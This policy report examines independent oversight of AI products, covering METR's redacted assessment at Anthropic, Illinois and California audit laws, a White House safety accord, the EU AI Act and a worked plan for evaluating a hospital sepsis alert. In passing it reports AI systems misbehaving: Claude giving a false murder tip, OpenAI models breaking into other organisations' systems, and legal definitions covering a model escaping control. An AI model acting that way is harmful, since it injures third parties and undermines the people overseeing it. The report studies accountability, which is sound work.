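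The table compares the arrangement at Anthropic with the audits in Gujarat and New York.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who publishes or receives the findings | Who can force a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Auditor reports to plant and regulator | Regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Auditor reports to regulator | Regulator |
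| Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Employer posts a summary | City, only if the employer breaks the audit and notice rules |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | METR, without fees from Anthropic | METR publishes, after redactions | Nobody outside Anthropic, under the agreement |

Payment is therefore less of a problem for METR than it is in New York or was under Gujarat's old system. The company's power comes from controlling access and publication, and the first large report produced under close access shows how much that power can matter.

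### What METR could and could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic paid METR no fee but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

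METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. One published basis for this estimate is a combined benchmark index, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when all developers' models were included.

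METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up research at one laboratory would help its rivals. But METR also thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and readers who cannot see it cannot form their own interpretation.

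For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR had already started work in August, which may explain the difference. Later reports will show whether Anthropic keeps to the narrower terms when the findings are commercially sensitive.

Close access also let METR compare a public claim with the private estimate behind it, which no outside test could have revealed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the same risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from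 the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but they leave readers with different impressions, and it took somebody with access to both versions to point this out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

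### Reasons for control, and objections to it

Developers justify keeping some control partly on security grounds. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets a few evaluators see the material and report their reasoned conclusions. Charnock and colleagues point out that giving evaluators close access makes accidental disclosure more likely, because people working in an office see things unrelated to their task. They also list the staff time an assessment takes and the company's fear that evaluators will uncover something embarrassing or illegal.

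The last of these worries is a reason for the public to want the assessment. A company can't openly redact a finding because it is embarrassing, but a broad right to redact confidential material may let it remove the same finding. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a narrow right of redaction, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and stating whether anything removed was material to the conclusions. They also recommend detailed reports at least every three months and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board. METR's November reports follow the recommendation on disclosing material redactions, so readers learned how much was missing, which they almost never do from a vendor's own report.

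Some critics think better terms would not be enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

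The essay appeared in September, before METR's main reports from Anthropic. METR has since publicly questioned Anthropic's account of its own warning threshold, so its staff's ties to the company do not prevent all criticism. But the disagreement was mild and concerned a judgement call, and it didn't require Anthropic to withdraw a model or change its plans. METR had also admitted, after its work at OpenAI, that worry about future invitations affected some of its drafting and editing. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic would only be breaking a promise if it shut out its evaluators, whereas banks are legally required to admit their examiners.

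The social ties are awkward because the people who best understand how these systems fail have often worked, studied or lived with people who build them. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave evaluators who were more independent but easier to mislead. But if all the evaluators have such ties, they are prone to the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe, and may share the company's sense of which risks matter. For example, an evaluator who mainly fears that AI will escape human control may not think to ask about the working conditions of data workers, and the company may not either.

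*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* raises the broader concern that if evaluators embedded in a few leading companies become the usual model of independent evaluation, the field will serve developers' concerns and neglect those of the organisations that use their products. Hospitals and public agencies, for example, need tests in their own settings, because a year of METR's work inside Anthropic might not show how a product handles a benefits letter. They rarely get the information from developers that such tests require.

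Widening the group of evaluators would help, although each has its own interests. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture, which partners with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers, is much too large to depend on Anthropic but gains when customers trust Claude. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Embedded assessment is weakest on repeatability. Gujarat's auditors changed their behaviour when they knew that somebody might measure the same smoke again, but nobody outside Anthropic can currently repeat METR's interviews or reread the redacted evidence.

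### Advisers and what happens to their advice

There is less evidence on advisers than on auditors. An audit produces a finding that someone can check, but advice often leaves no record outside the meeting where it was given. Nobody has run an experiment like the one in Gujarat to test whether advice improves AI products, and the official guidance mostly covers whom to consult.

Under Measure 1.3 of NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), organisations should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both, in regular assessments. They should also consult users, specialists in the field, people outside the team and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A vendor could therefore follow the measure by using an internal expert from another department and deciding for itself that it need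 not consult affected communities.

A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, requires federal agencies that use high-impact AI to complete an impact assessment that includes an independent review. High-impact AI includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The reviewer can work for the same agency but must not have been directly involved in developing the system. Such a reviewer doesn't depend on the vendor for work, but may still report to the managers who bought the product and would have to explain its failure.

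A company can also appoint a board of outside experts. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board with well-known members and a record of influence. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to.

In 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools. The project was far larger than the trial the board had rejected, and Smith announced it over the board's objections. Nine members resigned. Axon paused the project within days, but it was also facing widespread public criticism, so the resignations may not have been decisive.

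The members could only advise or resign. Their resignations attracted attention because nine prominent people had left, but they could resign only once. Their earlier success did not last either. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had resigned from the board, criticised the trial in the press.

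An adviser to the benefits office would be in a stronger position, because the client is the buyer and can refuse to sign the contract. But a manager who has already promised savings from the tool may be no more willing to listen than Axon was. The adviser's warning would then matter mainly if the city had agreed beforehand to publish it, so that councillors and claimants' lawyers could read it.

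## What laws and voluntary commitments now require

No law required Axon or Anthropic to let outsiders judge its products, so Axon could overrule its ethics board and Anthropic could shut out METR. In 2026 several American states passed laws on independent evaluation, and six large companies promised the White House to hire outside auditors. The European Union already had a law covering ordinary AI products, although its main requirements have not taken effect. Most of the rules that require an outside evaluator would not apply to a product like the benefits tool.

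### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own rules

California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and Illinois went further by adding a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train frontier models, defined as models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. This counts as second-party evaluation in this report because the developer hires the auditor.

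The company also writes most of the rules that the auditor applies. The act lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but lets each company set those thresholds. A company that follows a lenient framework could therefore get a better report than one that sets a strict standard and misses it. The auditor has to assess the company's internal controls but doesn't have to test any models.

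The Illinois act protects the auditor's independence in some ways. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs, unredacted. But a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the following year, which was the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat. Gujarat limited how many years in a row a firm could audit the same plant, but Illinois has no such limit.

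The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows the developer to keep the redactions in the version they see.

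A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. An audit that criticises the company carries no automatic penalty, although the attorney general, who is the only one able to sue under the act, could use it as evidence.

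Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly all failures of ordinary products. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A benefits tool that miscalculated the rent of every claimant in Chicago would not meet this definition.

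Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic would not have had to report Claude's false murder tip, because the tip injured nobody and Claude had not deceived Anthropic to get around its controls. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the California and New York laws cover only frontier models and the most severe harms.

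### Rules for evaluators

California has also started to regulate evaluators. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must act by 1 January 2028 on selecting and regulating independent verification organisations (IVOs). It will convene working groups to identify standards, and the IVOs it designates will report to the agency and the legislature every year. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and, according to CIO Dive, sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The law also bans anyone not on the register from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Auditors have until 2029 to register.

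SB 813 does not require any company to use an IVO. Under an early draft, if someone sued over injury or damage caused by a certified product, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. That would have given developers a reason to get certified, but also a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Legislators dropped the presumption, so demand for certification now depends on customers, insurers and future laws. The final version applies to any "AI system or model", so a city could in principle ask for an IVO's assessment of a benefits tool.

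*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Connecticut therefore controls the pool of evaluators and the criteria, which Illinois leaves largely to the developer. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

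The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. The IVOs would check whether each company was reducing catastrophic risks. A separate discussion draft from June would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation do most of the licensing. Government licensing would give evaluators a more uniform standard than Illinois does, but both proposals concern frontier models and catastrophic risk. Illinois could let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if the federal audit requirements were at least as strict.

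### The White House accord

The companies have also made promises that no law requires. On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

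- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed some with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The hiring deadline is a month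 before the standards are due, so a company could still be writing its standards when its auditor starts.

Trump argues that the companies can be left to oversee themselves because they have the most to lose. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He expects them to police each other. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the voluntary accord sets expectations and that the companies' leaders would provide oversight and transparency. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

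This is the economists' argument about reputation, and it is strongest for the failures the accord is meant to prevent. Customers and investors would notice at once if a company's model attacked a power grid. Voluntary action is also faster, since the signatories should have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. There is also a case for not fixing evaluation methods in law too early. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

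Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls and still keep the promise. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. Her objection is still a good one, given what happened when Gujarat's plants and the issuers of mortgage securities chose their own assessors.

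Mutual policing and internal checks also look weak. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but none of the four commitments lets one company inspect another's systems. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor might have stopped that, so it is perhaps the most useful part of the accord.

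Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. A company that never finished its audit would face no penalty under the accord. If the company advertised an audit that had not taken place, though, the FTC could pursue it for deception, as it pursued Workado. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start", and according to its text, it may later make sense to turn the measures into law.

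### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a much wider reach. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that people use to hire staff, judge creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits. If the benefits office were in Europe, a tool that worked out entitlements would probably count. The vendor could argue that the tool is exempt because it only does preparatory work for a caseworker, and the vendor is the first to make that judgement. Employers in New York are likewise the first to judge whether Local Law 144 covers their hiring tools.

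Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts the product on the market, to monitor the product for as long as it is in use. The provider must collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, and check that the product still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. No American rule described here puts such a broad duty on the makers of ordinary products. But the provider writes the monitoring plan, analyses the data and need not publish the results, so this is vendor-led evaluation required by law. A vendor could also comply without finding out what happened to claimants after their letters went out.

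Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths. Serious incidents include serious harm to even one person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A benefits tool that rejected claimants because of their ethnicity could trigger a report under Article 73, but would not in Illinois.

Deployers must monitor high-risk systems, warn the provider about risks and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the likely effects on people's rights before they first use most of these systems. The duty to keep logs may be the most useful to the city, since an outside evaluator could study the logs later.

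Outsiders have a small role in this process. Providers can usually assess and certify their own high-risk systems before putting them on sale. Some biometric systems need a check by a notified body, a government-approved testing organisation, unless the provider has fully applied the EU's agreed standards. For medical devices and other products that already need such a check, the notified body examines the AI at the same time. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body.

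None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In the meantime, those products must meet their own safety laws.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies partly on a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They may skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after searching. They also promise to give some external evaluators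 free access for further testing after release. The companies choose the evaluators in both cases.

### Which rules reach products in use

The table compares the rules and promises that commit companies to evaluation. It leaves out federal proposals and state laws on regulating or selecting evaluators.

| Rule | Who is evaluated | By whom | When | Who pays | What is published | What follows a failure |
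|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Auditor the developer hires | Yearly from 2028 | Developer | Summary and redacted report | Fines of up to $1m, then $3m |
| White House accord | Six companies | Auditor the company hires | No date for finishing | Company | No promise to publish findings | No legal penalty |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | Makers of listed and regulated products | Mostly the provider itself | Before sale and throughout use | Provider | Basic details, but no monitoring results | Orders to fix or withdraw; fines of up to €15m or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
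| EU code of practice | Models that pose systemic risks | Provider and external evaluators | Before and after release | Not fixed, but access after release is free | Summaries where needed | Similar fines if the provider breaches the Act itself |

The rules that involve outside evaluators cover a few very large companies and the worst disasters, while the EU rules for ordinary products in use mostly leave evaluation to the vendor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* criticises the American measures for concentrating on frontier companies and catastrophic risk. Its four authors work for organisations that would gain if the measures covered more, but the texts of the measures support the criticism. Local Law 144 is an exception because it requires an outside audit of ordinary hiring tools, though employers have published few of these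 audits.

Lawmakers have reasons for this focus. Nobody can undo a catastrophe, and a fault in one frontier model can spread to thousands of products built on it. A state can also monitor half a dozen developers more easily than every small company that sells software to a housing office. But this focus means that frequent, modest harms, which claimants may never notice, get the least outside attention.

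Suppose the benefits office is in Illinois. Its vendor is far too small to be covered by SB 315. The underlying model's developer will have an auditor, but that auditor will check the developer's framework for catastrophic risks and will have no reason to read the office's letters about rent. In Europe, from December 2027, the vendor would have to monitor the tool and the city would have to keep its logs, but neither would have to show the letters to an independent evaluator. In California, the city could look for a designated IVO once the state has designated some. In all three places, an outsider will probably check the letters only if the city arranges it, which is easiest to do before it signs the contract.

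## How to design an independent evaluation after deployment

Suppose a hospital is about to buy an AI sepsis alert. It has 1,000 adult stays a month, 7 per cent of which involve sepsis, and the vendor claims in its brochure that the alert catches 80 per cent of cases. The hospital has the most leverage to insist on an independent evaluation now, before it signs the contract. It wants to know within about 18 months whether the claim holds on its own wards, whether patients get treatment sooner, and whether to renew.

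### The claim and the contract

The hospital hires an adviser to rewrite the vendor's claim so that a test could prove it wrong. The brochure leaves out the definition of sepsis, the alert threshold and how early the alert fires. Timing alone determined whether Epic's first model looked good or useless. The adviser might write that, on adult wards and at the threshold the hospital will use, the alert fires before staff order antibiotics in at least 80 per cent of stays that meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, with no more than three false alarms for each correct alert. If the vendor will sign only for 60 per cent, the hospital finds that out before spending any money.

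Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim and working out what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data a system produces. They also warn that some information may be impossible to recover later if nobody collects it from the start. The contract should therefore give the hospital its own copy of every risk score, with the time and software version. That includes scores too low to trigger an alert, because they are needed to study the patients the alert missed. The hospital also needs the right to share the data with an evaluator, to publish the results and to test each update before it goes live.

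*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, reports that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on its software supplier to answer requests for data. As a result, the agency could not give state auditors complete and credible records in time, and later audits suffered.

A vendor may object that the data would expose trade secrets. This objection is weak for scores and times, which reveal little about how a model works. It is stronger for the model's inputs, which an evaluator might need to find out why the model misses patients on dialysis. Kalkar and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and a controlled computer environment that restricts copying. If the vendor still refuses, it should propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority should make a binding decision. EU law already lets large online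 platforms propose alternatives when researchers request their data. No arbitration authority exists for AI evaluations, so the hospital's contract would have to name an arbitrator.

The contract should also let the evaluator report that there was not enough evidence to judge a claim. Suppose the vendor withholds the dialysis patients' scores. An evaluator who could only pass or fail the alert might pass it based on the remaining patients. If the evaluator can instead report that nobody has shown the alert to work for dialysis patients, the hospital can leave it off in the dialysis unit, and the vendor gains nothing by withholding bad data.

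### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Neither the vendor nor the managers who bought the alert should choose the evaluator. An outsider could choose instead, as in Gujarat, perhaps a regional health authority that draws a name from a list of qualified firms and university teams. The hospital would pay the evaluator a fixed fee in stages, for work such as delivering the data and the final report. Kalkar and colleagues say evaluators should not earn more for finding more failures. Like Bazerman and colleagues, they would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

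These terms would be unusual even in medicine. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye. Only 38 per cent of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, 27 per cent reported which version of the model they tested, and 22 per cent calculated in advance how many patients they needed.

### How many patients the test needs

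Before the test begins, the evaluator writes a plan stating the question, software version, patients, methods and evidence needed for a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record this plan in advance, justify any later changes, and report planned tests separately from ideas that arose during the study. Otherwise an evaluator who finds no benefit overall could search twenty subgroups, find one in which the alert seemed to help, and claim the study was meant to test that subgroup.

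The plan has to say how many sepsis cases the test needs. To estimate the alert's sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) within a margin *d*, the number of cases needed is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the expected sensitivity, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Each case is either a catch or a miss, and the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), or 0.16 when *p* is 0.8. The variance of an average over *n* cases is 0.16/n, and its square root is the standard error. About 95 per cent of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to 5 percentage points and solving for *n* gives

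n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

Only patients with sepsis count towards the 246. Since 7 per cent of stays involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 246/0.07, or 3,500 stays, which take three and a half months to collect. The table shows how the time changes with the question.

| What the hospital wants to estimate | Sepsis cases | Stays | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of about 80%, within 5 points | 246 | 3,500 | 3.5 |
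| The same, within 2.5 points | 984 | 14,100 | 14 |
| Sensitivity within 5 points, even if it is really 50% | 385 | 5,500 | 5.5 |
| Sensitivity in a group with a tenth of the cases, within 10 points | 62 | 8,900 | 9 |
| Sensitivity in the same group, within 5 points | 246 | 35,100 | 35 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. A small group of patients needs as many cases as the whole hospital for the same precision, but those cases take much longer to collect. If dialysis patients account for a tenth of sepsis cases, the main test will include about 25 cases from that group. A sensitivity of 80 per cent among those 25 would have a margin of about 16 points, so the alert might catch anywhere from 64 to 96 per cent of sepsis cases in dialysis patients. The hospital can wait longer, accept the wide margin or combine its data with other hospitals'.

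Combining data also reduces the cost to a small vendor or hospital. Five hospitals of this size would see 246 sepsis cases in about three weeks and could split the evaluator's fee. Their combined data would be a good test of the vendor's general claim. But each hospital would contribute only about 49 cases, so its own estimate would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points, which would make it hard to tell whether one hospital had set up the alert badly.

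The formula assumes that the evaluator knows who had sepsis. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* warns that automatic criteria applied to records can disagree with bedside diagnoses. At least two clinicians who have not seen the alert's scores should therefore check a sample of the records, including some that the criteria marked as free of sepsis.

### The silent run

The alert first runs silently, calculating scores for real patients without showing the scores to staff. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month test of this kind at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. As each of 1,052 heart patients was admitted, the model predicted how long they would stay, and the researchers later compared its predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

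A silent run measures accuracy better than a live one because staff don't see the alerts and so can't act on them. Once the alert is live, a nurse may respond to a correct warning so quickly that the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis. The record then shows a false alarm, even though the alert may have worked as the hospital intended.

Suppose the alert catches 177 of the 246 cases, or 72 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 66 to 78 per cent, so the vendor's claim of 80 per cent has failed. The alert also fires in 490 stays without sepsis, or 2.8 false alarms for each correct one, which meets the contract's limit. Because the hospital has every score, the evaluator can work out how many more cases and false alarms a lower threshold would produce. If the hospital changes the threshold, the evaluator should test the new one on new patients, since a threshold chosen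 to suit these 246 cases will look better on them than on others.

The hospital also agrees in advance when to end the test, which might be if the alert catches fewer than 70 of the first 100 sepsis cases. An alert that catches 80 per cent of cases in the long run would fail this rule less than 1 per cent of the time, but one that catches 60 per cent would fail it about 97 per cent of the time. The contract has to let the hospital leave without a penalty if the alert fails, or its managers will be tempted to find a reason to carry on.

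A silent system may correctly identify a patient who is getting worse without alerting anyone. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that this complicates informed consent and the usual justification for a trial, which is that nobody yet knows which group will do better. That justification is reasonable at the start, because patients still receive their normal care and an untested alert could distract staff as easily as help them. It weakens as good results come in, so the silent run should end once it has enough cases.

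Patient privacy is easier to protect. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent test in Britain's National Health Service. The test used anonymised data, and hospitals' governance teams could approve it as a service evaluation. The sepsis evaluator needs to link each score to the patient's later record, but it can do this on the hospital's own computers and take away only totals, leaving out any group so small that a reader might recognise someone in it.

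Researchers want silent runs to become routine. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project on the subject, would like to make them a mandatory part of adopting medical AI. Silent runs are only part of an evaluation, because an accurate alert doesn't help patients unless someone acts on it.

### A staged rollout with a comparison group

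SCREEN, a trial in Saudi Arabia, shows how to measure whether an alert helps. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* sets out its design. For the first two months, the alert ran silently on all 45 wards in five hospitals. The researchers then made it visible on five more wards every two months, in random order, until every ward had it. In most periods, they could compare wards where the alert was visible with wards where it was still silent. This mattered because some wards took COVID-19 patients during the trial, which would have distorted a before-and-after comparison.

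In the trial of 60,055 patients, those on wards with the visible alert had a 15 per cent lower adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. Their doctors were also more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert. The alert used a short clinical checklist, not machine learning, so the result supports the method of evaluation more than any AI product.

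Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the journal article for stressing the relative reduction and never discussing whether the absolute difference was large enough to matter. If 4 per cent of patients would otherwise die, a 15 per cent reduction saves six lives per 1,000 patients, but if 1 per cent would die, it saves one or two. The hospital's plan should require both the relative and the absolute reduction to be reported.

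The plan should also have a date that outsiders can check. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues published their trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, in October 2021, after the last wards had switched on the alerts and shortly before follow-up ended. Registering the plan publicly before the first patient enters is a better safeguard.

A single hospital has too few sepsis patients to use this trial's main measure. If 15 per cent of its sepsis patients die and the alert could reduce that to 13 per cent, even a simple trial would need about 4,700 sepsis patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 840 cases a year, the hospital would need about 11 years to enrol that many.

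The hospital can instead measure how soon patients get antibiotics. If the times vary with a standard deviation of three hours, a simple trial would need about 250 sepsis patients in each group to detect an average gain of 45 minutes. The hospital could divide 12 wards into four groups, start with a two-month baseline and then switch on the alert in one more group every two months. Over ten months it would see about 700 sepsis cases, half of them with the alert visible. The cases beyond the 500 needed for a simple trial allow for similarities in care within each ward, though a statistician should check that there are enough.

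Speed of treatment is a useful measure only if the hospital also counts unnecessary treatment, because an alert that led doctors to give antibiotics to every feverish patient would score very well. The evaluator should therefore count antibiotic courses for patients who turned out not to have sepsis, and record how often staff ignored the alert. The hospital's clinical safety committee, not the vendor or the project's managers, should be able to pause the rollout if either figure passes an agreed limit.

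### Publication, reply and re-test

The contract sets a publication date before anyone knows the result. The vendor gets the report first, perhaps for 30 days, and can correct errors, dispute findings or fix faults. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator re-test each fix and check that it has not broken something else, and that unresolved disputes stay visible in the record.

They also propose separate versions of the report for different readers. The company and its overseer would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. This protects trade secrets, but the public version could easily leave out too much. For the sepsis alert, it should at least include the plan, the software version and the counts of hits, misses and false alarms, none of which would help a competitor copy the model.

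The alert may change before the report appears. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories release a new model about every two months, so a product built on one of their models could go through five versions during a ten-month rollout. The hospital can ask the vendor to freeze the live version, except for urgent fixes, and run each new version silently alongside it.

The hospital can also test a new version on the patient records from the silent run, which takes days instead of months. Suppose the new version catches 185 of the 246 cases, eight more than the old one. It could have caught 14 cases that the old version missed and missed six that the old version caught, and doctors should look at those six before anyone approves the update. If the product uses a language model, the same record may produce a different answer each time, so the evaluator should run each record several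 times.

The vendor must never see the replayed records, because it could tune the product to them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, a US government agency, has begun testing AI models on datasets that it also keeps hidden. The hospital should keep adding recent patients to its own set, since treatments and record-keeping change. A replay cannot show how nurses will respond to a new version, so a major update also needs a short live check.

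*Corticosteroids in septic shock* recommends a new evaluation whenever the model, the threshold or the input data change. The hospital might change an input without noticing, for example by buying a laboratory analyser that reports results in different units. The hospital should also order a re-test after a serious incident, or if the number of alerts jumps without a matching rise in sepsis.

### A shared fund

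Few hospitals could arrange all of this alone. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that organisations using AI say they need independent assurance but have no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. Fathom promotes IVOs, so it has an interest in finding this demand. The finding is still plausible, because a hospital that buys one sepsis alert a decade will have little experience of choosing evaluators.

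Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that AI companies would pay fees into. An administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting their plans, and a committee would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A company could object to an evaluator who had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose the replacement. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund, run by an independent non-profit.

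The clearinghouse proposed through the Federation of American Scientists would also accredit auditors and assign them neutrally, but companies could choose whether to join and pay. Its advocates argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so they want the government to oversee private auditors. A federal clearinghouse might face the same political pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a non-governmental body could accredit auditors, as one does for American engineering degrees.

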